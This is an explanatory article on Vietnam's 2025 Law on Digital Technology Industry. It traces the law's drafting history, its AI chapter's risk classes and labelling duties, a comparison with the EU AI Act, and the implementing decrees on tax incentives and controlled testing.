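# Vietnam's Law on Digital Technology Industry: its passage in June 2025, its AI chapter and its implementing decrees

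## Drafting, debate and vote, 2024 to June 2025

Vietnam's National Assembly passed the Law on Digital Technology Industry, No. 71/2025/QH15 (the DTI Law), on 14 June 2025. The law covers hardware, software, semiconductors, digital assets and artificial intelligence (AI). Chapter IV (Articles 41 to 45) contained the country's first statutory rules on AI, which took effect on 1 January 2026. A separate Law on Artificial Intelligence (the AI Law) repealed that chapter with effect from 1 March 2026.

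The DTI Law is mainly designed to build an industry, and most of it has little to do with controlling AI. It provides tax and land incentives for chipmakers and data centres, visas for foreign engineers, special zones for technology firms, and a controlled testing scheme (often called a sandbox) that exempts a company from some legal rules while it tries out a new product for a limited time. It also replaces the industry provisions in the 2006 Law on Information Technology. Five of the 90 articles in the first public draft dealt with AI, as did five of the 51 in the final text.

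### How Vietnam makes a law

A Vietnamese bill usually starts in a ministry, which writes a draft, publishes it for comment and obtains a legal appraisal from the Ministry of Justice. The Government then submits a revised text to the National Assembly under a formal letter called a *tờ trình*, and a specialised committee of the Assembly examines it. Deputies normally discuss the bill at one session and vote at the next. Between sessions, the specialised committee reworks the text with the drafting ministry and consults the Standing Committee, which runs the Assembly's business when the Assembly is not sitting. To pass, a bill needs the votes of more than half of all deputies, not just those present.

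The Ministry of Information and Communications (MIC) drafted the DTI Law, and the National Assembly's Committee on Science, Technology and Environment examined it. The bill went to the Assembly's eighth session in late 2024 and returned for a vote at the ninth session, held in May and June 2025.

The Government issues decrees to fill in what a law leaves to it, and individual ministers issue circulars, which rank below decrees. Both are binding, but neither may contradict a higher-ranking instrument. Drafters therefore decide, clause by clause, whether to settle a question in the law or delegate it. They delegated many questions about AI from the start, and responsibility for some of these moved from the minister to the Government after the first draft.

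### From the July draft to the Government's submission

MIC released its draft for public consultation in July 2024. Like other Vietnamese bills, it was laid out as a finished law, with the National Assembly's letterhead and the title *Luật Công nghiệp công nghệ số*. Articles 81 to 85 covered AI, and much of their wording followed the European Union's AI Act, which the EU had just adopted.

The definition of an AI system follows the EU's almost phrase by phrase. Both describe systems that have varying levels of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions that may affect physical or virtual environments. But the EU's definition refers to a "machine-based system", while MIC's draft refers to a system based on machine learning, which would exclude AI built on hand-written rules. This difference may be a translation error.

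Article 83 banned seven practices:

- influencing people by techniques they cannot notice, or by manipulation or deception, so that they suffer significant harm;
- exploiting weaknesses that come from age, disability or social and economic circumstances;
- scoring people on their social behaviour, where this leads to unjustified or unrelated disadvantage;
- predicting that someone will commit a crime from profiling or personality traits alone;
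- building face databases by untargeted collection from the internet or CCTV;
- inferring emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety purposes;
- sorting people by biometric data in order to infer sensitive facts about them.

The EU's list begins with the same seven items in the same order. The Vietnamese draft has no counterpart to the eighth, which restricts live facial recognition by police in public places.

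The rest of the July text was less detailed. Article 84 provided for risk levels but named none, and it left the classification, safeguards and obligations to MIC guidance. Article 85 required a machine-readable label on everything that AI produced. MIC was also to write a code of AI ethics and a five-year programme to promote AI. The five articles did not divide duties between the company that builds a system and the company that sells or runs it.

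Draft 4.0 followed in August 2024, under the same National Assembly letterhead and the title *Luật Công nghiệp công nghệ số*. It moved away from the European model. The drafters cut the bill to 68 articles and gave AI its own chapter, Articles 60 to 63. They replaced the borrowed definition with a shorter one of their own: a digital technology product that simulates human intelligence and uses data to analyse, infer and produce content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions, according to objectives that humans set.

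They also replaced the seven bans with one clause, Article 7.5, against developing, supplying or using AI for the purpose of manipulation, deception, discrimination, or violation of privacy, human rights or the interests of others. The new wording was broader but probably weaker in practice, because it depended on purpose. A company that scraped faces from the internet to fill a database would have broken the July text by that act alone, whereas under the August text an inspector would have had to show that the company's purpose was to violate privacy or to do something else the clause listed.

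But draft 4.0 added a definition of high-risk systems and a list of duties by role, neither of which was in the July text. The definition covered systems that may harm health, safety or lawful rights and, after a semicolon, systems with high impact, many users and a large amount of training computation. The semicolon leaves it unclear whether a system had to meet both parts. Three exceptions, again close to European wording, excluded systems that perform a narrow task, improve the result of finished human work, or flag departures from earlier results. Developers had eight duties, including fair treatment of users, risk assessment before release, regular checks for security flaws, logs of the development process and good training data. Providers had to meet the first six of the eight, give users full information and set up a channel for requests.

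The Government sent its bill to the Assembly on 25 September 2024, under submission No. 492/TTr-CP. A side-by-side table, *Bảng so sánh dự thảo Luật Công nghiệp công nghệ số*, shows the wording of that bill next to the committee's later revision. In the September text, AI occupied Articles 64 to 68. The drafters resolved the semicolon problem by splitting the class in two, with high-risk systems in one clause and high-impact systems, still defined partly by training computation, in another. They expanded the principles from two clauses to six, adding transparency, explainability, accountability and risk management throughout a system's life. The bill left the criteria for both classes to the Government, which means a decree, as draft 4.0 had done for its single class, whereas in July the criteria had been left to MIC alone.

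The September bill also dropped a planned national committee. The July draft had set up a National Committee for the Promotion of Digital Technology Industry, chaired by a member of the Government's leadership, with ministers as members and MIC as its standing office. Draft 4.0 kept the committee in Article 64.4. Its job was to coordinate investment and industrial programmes, not to supervise AI. The corresponding article of the September bill has three clauses, none of which provides for a committee. The enacted law has no committee either, and it names the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) as the responsible ministry. The September change explains why some online trackers of AI legislation still mistakenly describe a national committee and name MIC as the authority under the DTI Law.

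### The committee's revision and the text for the ninth session

In December 2024, between the Assembly's sessions on the DTI bill, the Politburo, the leading body of the Communist Party, issued Resolution 57 on breakthroughs in science, technology, innovation and digital transformation. A Politburo resolution is not a law, but state bodies are expected to turn it into law, and the DTI bill was already before the Assembly. The resolution's influence on the bill is clearest in the funding provisions. Under Resolution 57, at least 3 percent of annual state spending should go to these fields, and the bill's text for the ninth session drew state funding for the digital technology industry from that 3 percent.

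Second, Vietnam merged MIC, the ministry that had written the bill, into MOST from 1 March 2025 as part of a wider reduction in the number of ministries. The committee's revision that month replaced MIC with MOST throughout the bill.

The March revision moved AI to Articles 49 to 52. The September bill had required a label on every digital product generated by an AI system. The committee limited this duty to types of product on a list that MOST would draw up, and called for a clear "identification sign" instead of a label. It also removed developers of open-source AI from the list of developer duties. The September bill had included a principle that AI must not replace humans or escape their control, and the committee kept only the requirement about control. That cut was sensible because the bill was meant to spread automation, and a literal ban on replacing people would have covered a good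 part of the industry the law was supposed to promote.

Other edits added duties. Providers would have had to give users technical documents on how the algorithm works, show the identification sign on AI output and meet duties under consumer law. Developers gained a duty to respect intellectual property, and sector ministries were to issue ethical guidance for their own fields. The comparison table marks all these changes in the AI articles but gives no reasons beside them, so the committee's motives can only be inferred from the wording.

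By the end of April 2025 the drafters had a text of 57 articles for the ninth session, with AI in Articles 44 to 48. This version differs from the March one more than the dates would suggest, and in most respects it is lighter:

- Only *serious* harm now made a system high-risk, though the drafters added public interests and social order to the things it might harm.
- Training computation disappeared from the definition of the second class. The test became multi-purpose use together with large numbers of users, parameters and data, and the class took the name that later translations give as "AI systems with significant impacts".
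- The exception for systems that check earlier human work now applied only where the system was not meant to replace a human decision.
- Developers, who had carried the longest list of duties since August, now had only to follow the general principles. Risk assessment and safety monitoring passed to providers, and the duty to ensure human oversight went to deployers, whom this text for the first time separated from providers.
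- The duty to give users documents on the algorithm was gone.

A duty not found in the earlier AI articles required that people dealing directly with an AI system be told it was AI, unless this was obvious. MOST was also to prepare a national strategy for AI research and use, for the Prime Minister to issue. The July draft had given MIC a similar task, a five-year programme, but the AI articles of the drafts in between had left it out. Article 11 kept the single clause of banned purposes and added an item against using AI to act "against humankind". The clause no longer included the word "develop", so it covered only supply, deployment and use.

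| Text | AI articles | Risk classes | Marking of AI output | Ministry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 draft | 81–85 | Levels for MIC to define | Machine-readable label on all output | MIC |
| Draft 4.0, August 2024 | 60–63 | One high-risk class, three exceptions | Label on all output | MIC |
| Government bill, September 2024 | 64–68 | High-risk and high-impact | Label on all output | MIC |
| Committee revision, March 2025 | 49–52 | High-risk and high-impact | Sign on listed product types | MOST |
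| Text for the ninth session, April 2025 | 44–48 | High-risk (serious harm) and significant impacts | Sign on listed products; notice to people who deal with AI | MOST |

The sandbox rules, which would let a company test an AI system that existing law did not allow, also changed. The July draft set a limit of two years and explicitly encouraged small AI suppliers to take part. Draft 4.0 raised the limit to three years, and the March revision returned it to two, with one possible extension of up to two more years. In March the committee proposed admitting only products with low risk to users and the market. The April text replaced that condition with a requirement for a plan to manage risks and protect consumers, which opened the scheme to riskier products, including AI.

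The AI provisions weakened unevenly across the drafts. The bans shrank to one clause in August 2024 and stayed that way, but the duty to label all AI output lasted until the committee's revision of March 2025. The duties by role grew in August 2024, then moved away from developers in the spring of 2025. The tone shifted steadily. In August 2024 the bill's general policy article encouraged "safe, trustworthy" AI, while the equivalent clause in April 2025 promoted AI in every sector and every aspect of economic and social life.

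### The vote

The Assembly passed the law on the morning of 14 June 2025. VietnamPlus reports in *Law on Digital Technology Industry, amended Law on Chemicals adopted* that 441 of 445 deputies voted in favour. Le Quang Huy, the chairman of the examining committee, presented the final revisions. The agency's summary of his report mostly covers investment, talent and digital assets. It lists AI as a priority for research, application and training, but does not mention risk classes or identification signs.

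Some reports give a different figure for the same vote. *Vietnam adopts law on digital technology industry* (2025), from the regulatory news service MLex, gives "over 92 percent" beside "441 out of 445", which is 99 percent. Both can be right if the lower figure is a share of all deputies, including those who did not vote, since 441 votes are between 92 and 93 percent of an Assembly with 475 to 479 sitting members. Vietnamese announcements often calculate the share this way because the constitutional majority is based on all deputies.

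The law as passed has 6 chapters and 51 articles, six articles fewer than the draft sent to the Assembly on 9 May (Tô, 2025, *The law regulating the principles of developing and controlling artificial intelligence*). The AI chapter kept its five articles, which moved up three places to become Articles 41 to 45. Most of the law was to apply from 1 January 2026, but the provisions on industry finance, investment incentives and support for start-ups applied from 1 July 2025, so companies could claim the benefits six months before the AI duties began.

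Tô also reports that the Standing Committee defended limiting the law's provisions on digital assets to general principles and leaving the detail to the Government, arguing that this approach would be flexible, feasible and in line with international practice. The AI chapter is constructed the same way, so companies could not know which requirements would apply to a high-risk system until the Government had issued a decree.

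After the vote, Vietnam's Ministry of Science and Technology called Vietnam the first country in the world with a separate law on the digital technology industry (*National Assembly adopts Law on Digital Technology Industry*, 2025, credited to *Vietnam Investment Review*). It presented the law as carrying out Resolution 57 and the later Resolution 68, on the private sector, and listed what the law took from them: incentives for companies, skilled workers, infrastructure, support for start-ups, state orders for technology and controlled testing. The list does not include rules for AI. The claim to be first is the ministry's own and covers only laws on the industry; the EU had passed a law regulating AI a year earlier.

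## What the law required of AI systems

The enacted law covers AI in three clauses of its general provisions, one entry in the list of an industry database's contents, and the five articles of Chapter IV. Its two English translations differ in places. The Official Gazette's version, the National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Digital Technology Industry 2025, No. 71/2025/QH15* (2025), refers to "large-impact" systems and to entities "using" AI. A second version, the National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Digital Technology Industry* (2025), has "significant impacts" and "implementation" instead. Both "using" and "implementation" refer to deployers, who have authority to manage a system, and not to members of the public who type questions into one.

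### Definition, promotion and prohibited uses

Article 3.9 returned to a definition of an AI system close to the EU's, which the drafters had borrowed in July 2024 and dropped that August. It covered machine-based systems that infer their outputs from the input they receive, not only those based on machine learning, as the July draft had. Murata and Nguyen (2025), in the law firm Nishimura & Asahi's newsletter *Vietnam*, see the final wording as an effort to harmonise Vietnamese law with that of more developed countries. The law firm Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam* instead compares it with the definition of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which the EU's resembles.

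One difference from the EU's text may only be a matter of translation. The EU's text, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI* reproduces, covers systems that "may" adapt after deployment. In the Gazette's English, an AI system "becomes capable of adapting", which would exclude a model whose parameters stay fixed once it is on sale. The second translation has "varying levels" of adaptability, which could include none. This broader meaning is more likely, since the narrow one would exclude much of the AI in use.

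Article 3.9 also classed AI systems as digital technology products, which brought them under the law's general rules for such products. The law applied to Vietnamese and foreign organisations taking part in the industry in Vietnam, but not to activities that serve only defence, security or the protection of state secrets.

The promotion policy in Article 4.7 directed the State to spread AI through the economy, turn it into "a new production method" and give its development and use the most favourable incentives, but it placed no duty on companies. Other articles set out the benefits. Murata and Nguyen list special investment incentives for projects that develop AI systems or AI data centres, and a five-year income tax exemption for qualified specialists.

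Article 12.6 prohibited using, providing or deploying AI to harm national interests, defence, security, social order, public interests or the rights and interests of people and organisations, or to destroy "fine customs and traditions". Unlike the August 2024 draft, it did not name manipulation, deception or discrimination. It added little to Article 12.1, which forbade exploiting any digital technology industry activity to harm nearly the same interests. Article 12.1 may even reach further than Article 12.6, which did not mention developing AI. Article 13 counts research and development as part of making digital technology products, so Article 12.1 could have covered someone who built a system in order to hurt people.

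### Principles and strategy

Article 41 set seven principles for developing, providing and deploying AI:

- service to human prosperity and happiness, with higher productivity, fairness, and respect for ethics, national values and human rights;
- transparency, accountability and explainability, and AI that does not exceed human control;
- cybersecurity;
- compliance with the law on data and personal data;
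- the ability to control AI algorithms and models;
- control of risks throughout a system's life cycle;
- compliance with consumer law and other relevant laws.

Control has different meanings in the second and fifth principles. Under the second, people must be able to keep the system in check while it operates. The fifth covers the algorithms and models inside the system, which only someone with access to them can control. A company that rents a model over the internet usually has no such access, which probably explains why the law exempted deployers from the fifth principle.

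MOST had already issued nine AI principles in its Decision 1290, for companies to follow voluntarily (Nguyen and Dao, 2025, *A Risk-Based Approach to Artificial Intelligence Regulation*). The seven principles in the DTI Law were binding, because Article 45 obliged all three groups to comply with them, though deployers had to comply with only six. But the law didn't specify how to judge compliance, such as how much of a decision a company had to be able to explain. Article 41.2 left ministers to give guidance for their own sectors "based on practical conditions" and set no deadline.

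Article 42 bound only the State. It required annual implementation plans for the national AI strategy that MOST was to prepare.

### The two regulated classes

Article 43 set extra requirements for two classes of system. A high-risk system was one whose use "in certain cases" could seriously harm health, human or citizens' rights, the lawful interests of people and organisations, public interests, or social order and safety. The Gazette's translation reads "pose risks or cause serious harm", which would make any risk enough. In the second translation, and in Murata and Nguyen's summary, the risk must be serious too. That reading makes more sense, because almost any software poses some risk to somebody's interests.

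The article then made three exceptions, for systems designed:

- to perform one or more specific tasks with a limited scope of impact;
- to help people optimise the results of their work;
- to check finished human work for errors, without the aim of replacing human decisions.

Mondaq's *AI regulations come into focus in Vietnam's draft law on digital technology*, a note on an earlier draft of the law, calls these exceptions a "whitelist". The exceptions depend on what a system's makers designed it for, while the main definition depends on the harm it could do. A system could therefore be capable of serious harm and still fall outside the class. The law did not require a company that relied on an exception to record its reasons.

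The law kept the April 2025 test for AI systems with significant impacts. To qualify, a system had to serve multiple purposes and have many users, many parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) and a large amount of data. The law gave no figure for any of these conditions. Murata and Nguyen count three classes of AI system, while Nguyen and Dao count four because the latter include the remaining systems, on which Article 43 imposed no requirements.

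Article 43.3 listed what the requirements for both classes would cover: technical requirements, transparency in storing and providing information, data governance, supervision and inspection, cybersecurity, and "other necessary requirements". Article 43.4 ordered the Government to elaborate them according to the needs of each sector, which meant a decree. The September 2024 bill had also left the criteria for both classes to the Government, but the enacted order covered only the requirements. The article set no thresholds for users, parameters or data and did not expressly order anyone to set them. A decree could therefore have fully complied with Article 43.4 and still left companies unsure whether it applied to them.

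The law delegated the requirements, but not classification itself, to the Government. Nguyen and Dao go further than the text when they argue that it left classification to individual ministries, so that one system might count as high-risk in one sector and harmless in another. But the law named no body to settle what "serious" or "large" meant, so ministries could still have reached conflicting answers.

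Nguyen and Dao also object that one class is defined by consequences and the other by technical scale, and that a system could fall into both. The overlap was less important because the law attached the same requirements to both classes. But the exceptions applied only to the high-risk class, so a system excluded from that class could still count as one with significant impacts.

### Notice, identification sign and database

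Article 44.1 kept the duty to tell people they were dealing with AI, unless this was obvious to them. It was the most concrete rule in the chapter that applied from 1 January 2026 without a further decree or list. The law did not explain when the use of AI was obvious.

Article 44.2 required an identification sign only on products listed by the Minister of Science and Technology, so no product needed one until the minister issued a list. VietNamNet's *Vietnam mandates AI-generated content labels starting in 2026* opens by saying that AI-generated products must carry marks from 1 January 2026, and mentions the list only further down. The sign did not have to be visible, since it was enough that either users or machines could recognise it. The minister was to check compliance with both the notice and the sign.

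Outside the AI chapter, Article 34.2(dd) included the two regulated classes of AI system in the national database on the digital technology industry, along with AI-made products that had to carry a sign. Article 35 required organisations active in the industry to update their information every quarter or on request. These rules gave companies another reason to find out which class their systems were in, but they did not require a licence or registration before sale.

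### Who owed what

Article 45 divided the duties among three groups. Developers research and build AI systems, providers market them under their own brand, and deployers have authority to manage them. One company could belong to more than one group.

| Rule | Developer | Provider | Deployer | What it needed to take effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six of the seven principles (Art. 41.1) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing further |
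| Principle on controlling algorithms and models (Art. 41.1(dd)) | Yes | Yes | No | Nothing further |
| Sector guidance on the principles (Art. 41.2) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Guidance from the sector's minister |
| Notice to users (Art. 44.1) | No | Yes | No | Nothing further |
| Identification sign (Art. 44.2) | No | Yes | No | MOST's list of products |
| Requirements for the two regulated classes (Art. 43.3) | No | Yes | Yes | Government decree |

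The law gave providers the most duties. Developers had to follow only its principles, even for a high-risk system, so the company that trained a model had no specific duty to test it or to pass information to the firms that built on it.

None of the three needed a licence. The law firm DFDL reports in *Vietnam* that the law required government approval for AI in sensitive sectors such as critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Articles 41 to 45 contain no such requirement, although the government might have tried to add one by decree under "other necessary requirements".

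### Example: screening loan applicants

Suppose a foreign laboratory trains a large general-purpose language model. A software firm in Hanoi builds a chatbot on the model and sells it to a bank under the firm's own brand. The chatbot asks loan applicants about their income and debts, estimates how likely they are to repay, and sends a recommendation to a loan officer, who decides whether to approve the loan.

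The chatbot is clearly an AI system under Article 3.9. Whether it is high-risk depends first on whether a wrong refusal does *serious* harm to someone's rights or lawful interests. The case for serious harm is fairly strong if the model marks down applicants from a particular province or ethnic group, but much less certain if it only misjudges one person's income. Nguyen and Dao raise the same problem with "serious harm" in the later draft AI Law, asking whether it would include a recruitment error that deprives someone of a job, or only physical harm.

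Even if the harm is serious enough, the software firm can try the exceptions:

- Screening loans is a specific task, but its scope of impact is hardly limited if every applicant to a large bank has to go through it.
- The error-checking exception fails, because the chatbot does its work before the loan officer, not after.
- The exception for helping people optimise their work is the firm's best argument, since a tool that prepares recommendations for a loan officer fits the plain wording.

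The last argument would fail if the firm had designed the chatbot to reject applicants by itself. But because the exception depends on how a system is designed, it might still cover an advisory tool whose recommendations the bank's staff approve without reading.

The chatbot could also have significant impacts. It has one purpose and serves one bank's applicants, but its underlying model has many purposes, users and parameters and was trained on a great deal of data. The law regulated "systems" and had no separate rules for models, so it is unclear whether an inspector should have measured the chatbot or the model. If the model's scale counted, the exceptions would not have helped.

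The laboratory, as developer, must follow only the seven principles. If it sells access to the model in Vietnam under its own name, it is also a provider of that product. The software firm must follow the principles and make sure that the chatbot tells applicants it is AI. It must also add an identification sign if the chatbot's output is on MOST's list, and meet the decree's requirements if the chatbot is in either regulated class. The bank must follow six principles, including fairness, explainability and data protection, and must meet the decree's requirements if the chatbot is in either regulated class. It does not have to tell applicants that the chatbot is AI, but hiding the chatbot's notice from them would be hard to reconcile with the transparency principle.

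If the bank instead puts its own name on the chatbot and offers it to customers, the bank becomes the provider and must give the notice, and the software firm may have only a developer's duties. In either case, the AI chapter gave a rejected applicant no right to an explanation or to a review by a human.

### Comparison with the EU's AI Act

The same chatbot is easier to classify in the EU. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* lists systems that evaluate individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk. The European Commission's *Essential Services* guidance includes scores that only support a lending decision, but excludes chatbots that just help applicants fill in the form. The EU's exceptions would not help the software firm. According to the European Commission's *Article 6*, a listed system is always high-risk if it profiles people, and estimating someone's ability to repay from personal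 data is profiling.

The Vietnamese exceptions resemble the EU's but are looser. The EU exempts a system that improves "a previously completed human activity", while the Vietnamese text covers any help in optimising work. The EU has a fourth exception, for preparatory tasks, but all four apply only if the system poses no significant risk of harm, and a provider using one must document its assessment and register the system. Even so, *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a paper on certifying AI systems, cites the legal scholar Wachter's view that industry lobbying produced broad carve-outs in the EU's version.

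The significant-impacts class roughly corresponds to the EU's rules for general-purpose models. *Bounding the Black Box* notes that the EU imposes additional duties above 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of the computation used in training. Nguyen and Dao criticise Vietnam for setting no such threshold, but would have revised the class rather than dropped it, because some systems affect rights and markets without being dangerous enough for strict controls. The AI Law uses three risk tiers, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors*.

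The AI chapter lacked several parts of the EU system. It had no conformity assessment, in which an EU provider shows that a high-risk system meets the legal requirements. For the loan chatbot, the difference is smaller than it sounds, because under the European Commission's *Article 43* providers of credit-scoring systems do this assessment themselves, by internal control. The chapter also did not require anyone to report accidents, whereas EU providers must report serious incidents within 15 days at most, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73 Reporting of Serious Incidents*. A Vietnamese decree could perhaps have added both duties under "supervision and inspection".

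The AI chapter also set no penalties, unlike the EU's AI Act, which has a chapter on them. The DTI Law has only a general clause, Article 5.1(h), that makes handling violations part of the State's management of the industry. Any fine for a missing AI notice would have had to come from another legal instrument.

Nguyen and Dao's most serious criticism is that the DTI Law prohibited harmful purposes but no type of AI system. They argue that ordinary monitoring cannot deal with covert manipulation or social scoring. They also object to how much the law left to decrees. They argue that Article 14 of Vietnam's 2013 Constitution allows only the National Assembly to limit people's rights, and that risk rules limit those rights because they can restrict or stop a business. This argument has force because the statute gave the Government a list of headings, the last of them open-ended, and set almost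 no limits on what it could write under them.

Other commentators emphasize the law's economic purpose more. Yoo and Dinh (2025), in *Facing economic challenges, Vietnam takes different approach in AI law*, describe flexible regulation that addresses high-risk uses without stringent restrictions, though they too report that undefined details worried global technology companies. Baker McKenzie fairly describes the risk classification as similar to the EU's only "to a certain extent".

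The EU had not solved the problem of classification either. Nguyen and Dao cite a survey of 106 AI systems there in which 18 percent were high-risk, 42 percent were low-risk and 40 percent could not be clearly classified. The EU also applied its rules later. Its transparency duties began on 2 August 2026, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, seven months after Vietnam's notice duty. Mondaq reports that an amendment in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules for credit assessment to 2 December 2027.

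In June 2025, Murata and Nguyen expected the Vietnamese authorities to enforce some provisions loosely at first, for lack of detailed guidance. They still advised companies to start preparing because they thought it very possible that the Government would finish the detailed rules by 1 January 2026.

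## Decrees and circulars, July 2025 to January 2026

Three articles of the DTI Law took effect on 1 July 2025: Article 11 on funding for the industry, Article 28 on investment incentives and Article 29 on support for start-ups. The rest, including the AI chapter, took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners (2025) says the three articles took effect early so that companies could get support before full implementation.

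The gap also gave the Government and MOST time to write the decrees and circulars the law depended on. By 1 January they had rules on personnel, technology zones, favoured products and controlled testing. The two decrees the Government signed at the end of December contained no requirements for high-risk AI systems or those with significant impacts.

### The implementation plan of September 2025

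The Government's news portal reported on 10 September, in VGP's *Gov't approves plan to implement Law on Digital Technology Industry* (2025), that the Government had approved a plan for carrying out the law. Doanh nghiệp Hội nhập's *Government's plan to implement Law on Digital Technology Industry approved* (2025) gives the division of work:

| Ministry | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| MOST | Decree detailing several articles of the law | To the Government before 30 September 2025 |
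| MOST | Decree on concentrated digital technology zones | To the Government before 30 September 2025 |
| Ministry of Finance | Decree on managing digital assets | To the Government before 30 September 2025 |
| MOST | Five circulars | In force from 1 January 2026 |
| MOST | Development programme for the industry, for the Prime Minister to approve | Before 31 December 2025 |
| MOST, with other agencies | Semiconductor strategy, for the Prime Minister to issue | None reported |

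This summary of the plan mentions no decree or circular on AI, but the "several articles" in MOST's first decree could have included Article 43, on the two regulated classes. One of the five circulars could also have listed the products that needed an identification sign under Article 44.

### What the Government and MOST issued

The Government signed both of MOST's decrees on 31 December 2025, the day before most of the law took effect. Decree 353/2025 has 36 articles on industry activities, high-quality personnel and controlled testing, and replaced a 2007 decree on the information technology industry. The Official Gazette published it on 23 January 2026, three weeks after it took effect. Decree 354/2025 covers concentrated digital technology zones, which are special areas for technology firms.

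MOST had issued Circulars 26 and 30 to 34 in October and November. Circular 31, the one that names AI products, is a list of key digital technology products and services in ten groups. According to Nam Anh (2025), in *List of 10 groups of key digital technology products and services*, MOST built it partly from 16 products on a 2021 list. AI shares the first group with digital twins (virtual copies of physical things) and virtual and augmented reality. Kim Anh (2025), in *List of 10 groups of key digital technology products and services announced*, gives the items in that group:

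- Vietnamese language models;
- virtual assistants;
- specialised AI;
- digital twins;
- the metaverse;
- smart devices that process AI.

Products on the list are eligible for tax incentives, state support and preferential customs treatment, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Circular Promulgating the List of Key Digital Technology Products and Services*. The label "specialised AI" could describe most AI software built for one job, including the loan-screening chatbot in the earlier example. Circular 31 took effect only on 1 January 2026, so a company whose claim depended on the new list may have gained little from the earlier start of Article 28.

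Circular 31 listed the products the State wanted to support. The Minister of Science and Technology was also responsible for a separate list of products that had to carry an identification sign. A company selling a virtual assistant, for example, did not have to mark the assistant's output just because virtual assistants were on the Circular 31 list.

### Tax incentives for AI projects

According to MOST's January 2026 handbook on the law, projects that develop AI systems or build AI data centres pay corporate income tax at 10 percent for 15 years, with no tax for four years and half the rate for the next nine.

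Suppose a new AI data centre makes a taxable profit of VND 100 billion a year (a little under US$4 million) for 15 years, and that the four tax-free years start together with the 10 percent rate:

| Years | Rate under the incentive | Tax under the incentive | Tax at the standard 20 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 0 percent | 0 | VND 80 billion |
| 5–13 | 5 percent | VND 45 billion | VND 180 billion |
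| 14–15 | 10 percent | VND 20 billion | VND 40 billion |
| Total | | VND 65 billion | VND 300 billion |

The company pays about 4 percent of its profit in tax over the period and saves VND 235 billion. The saving would be smaller if the 15 years began while the data centre was still making losses, because fewer profitable years would be taxed at the low rate.

Larger projects can get better terms. According to the Vietnam Chamber of Commerce and Industry (VCCI, 2025), MOST presented a package for projects of at least VND 6 trillion (over US$200 million) at a press conference in June 2025. The package offers a 5 percent tax rate for 37 years, with six years free of tax and the next 13 at half the rate. A company with a profit of VND 1 trillion every year would pay about VND 1.2 trillion in tax over the 37 years, instead of VND 7.4 trillion at the standard rate. It would also pay no land rent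 for up to 22 years and a quarter of the normal rent after that.

VCCI also reports that companies may deduct up to 200 percent of their research and development spending from taxable profit. A company that spends VND 10 billion on research could deduct up to VND 20 billion. The extra VND 10 billion would save it VND 2 billion at the standard rate, but only VND 500 million at 5 percent and nothing in a tax-free year. The deduction is worth more to an established software company paying full tax than to a data centre in its first years.

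The Government of Vietnam's *Decree 353/2025/ND-CP measures to implement Law on Digital Technology Industry* (2025) confirms in Article 3 that making digital technology products qualifies for the incentives in Article 28 of the law, and that research and development qualifies for those in Articles 16 and 17. AI systems count as digital technology products, so the decree covers them without mentioning them separately. It does not set tax rates.

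The handbook's rates date from the start of 2026. A new Law on High Technology took effect on 1 July 2026, and it also offers tax incentives for high-tech activities and for work on strategic technologies (EY, 2026). A company planning an AI project now would need to check which law gives it better terms.

### Controlled testing under Decree 353

More than half of Decree 353 deals with controlled testing. Chapter IV (Articles 13 to 34) implements Article 8 of the DTI Law together with Article 21 of the Law on Science, Technology and Innovation, also from 2025. The chapter does not mention AI, but an AI product can enter the scheme if it meets four conditions:

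- It combines different digital technologies, or combines digital technology with a product or service from another sector.
- Existing law either does not cover its use or differs from what the product needs, and this prevents the company from introducing it.
- The company has a plan to manage and remedy risks and to protect participants and others involved.
- The product is innovative and can bring benefits, add value and promote technological development.

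Suppose a firm in Da Nang wants to run driverless delivery robots on public pavements, and traffic law has no category for them. The robots meet the first condition because they combine AI with a delivery service, and the second because the firm cannot legally operate them. The loan chatbot would probably fail the second condition, because nothing in the AI chapter stopped the software firm from selling it. A language model on its own might also fail the first, if the licensing agency treated it as a single technology.

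A high-risk AI system can take part in the scheme if the company's plan for managing the risks satisfies the licensing agency. The conditions do not restrict the scheme to low-risk products, as the National Assembly's committee had proposed in March 2025.

#### Who licenses a test

The agency depends on where the test takes place. If the robots stay within Da Nang, the firm applies to the city's People's Committee, the local executive authority. If they also operate in a neighbouring province, it applies to the ministry responsible for that kind of product. The Prime Minister settles disagreements about which agency has jurisdiction. Tests of data products follow the separate law on data.

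This arrangement puts local governments in charge of many first tests of new technology, including AI. They must coordinate with the relevant ministries. But the decree does not require them to have AI specialists or to use a common method for judging an AI system's risks, so two provinces could reasonably reach different decisions about the same robot.

#### From application to permit

1. The firm submits a request, a testing plan, an assessment of the effects on participants and others, a report on the product's benefits and novelty, a safety plan and technical documents. The safety plan must cover cybersecurity, complaints and compensation.
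2. The agency has five working days to confirm that the file is complete or ask for what is missing. The firm then has 15 days to supply it.
3. The agency examines a valid file with other relevant bodies within 60 days, and may inspect the product. If it asks for an explanation, the firm again has 15 days to reply.
4. The agency issues a permit stating the duration, place, scope and objects of the test, or refuses in writing with reasons.
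5. The firm must start within 90 days of receiving the permit, unless the agency accepts in writing that events outside the firm's control prevent it.

The examination period was 60 days, while the AI chapter was in force for 59. Even a firm that submitted a complete application on 1 January 2026 might therefore not have received an answer before the AI Law replaced the chapter.

#### Duration and supervision

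A permit lasts up to three years, and the agency may extend it once for up to three more. The maximum is therefore six years, compared with four in the committee's revision of March 2025. The firm must request an extension at least 60 days before the permit expires.

During the test, the firm reports and the agency inspects every six months, with extra inspections when the agency detects a risk. If an incident occurs, the agency suspends the test and the firm has 30 days to fix the problem or adopt a plan to fix it. The firm needs written approval to resume. Time under suspension does not count towards the three years. The agency ends the test early if the firm misses the 30-day deadline, gives false information, breaks the terms of the permit or causes a major incident that affects public safety.

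The agency also ends a test once official rules for the product are complete and in force. The State is supposed to use the test results when it decides whether to change the law, so a successful test can help produce the rules that end it. The Da Nang firm, for example, could lose its exemption in the second year and have to modify its robots to meet the new rules.

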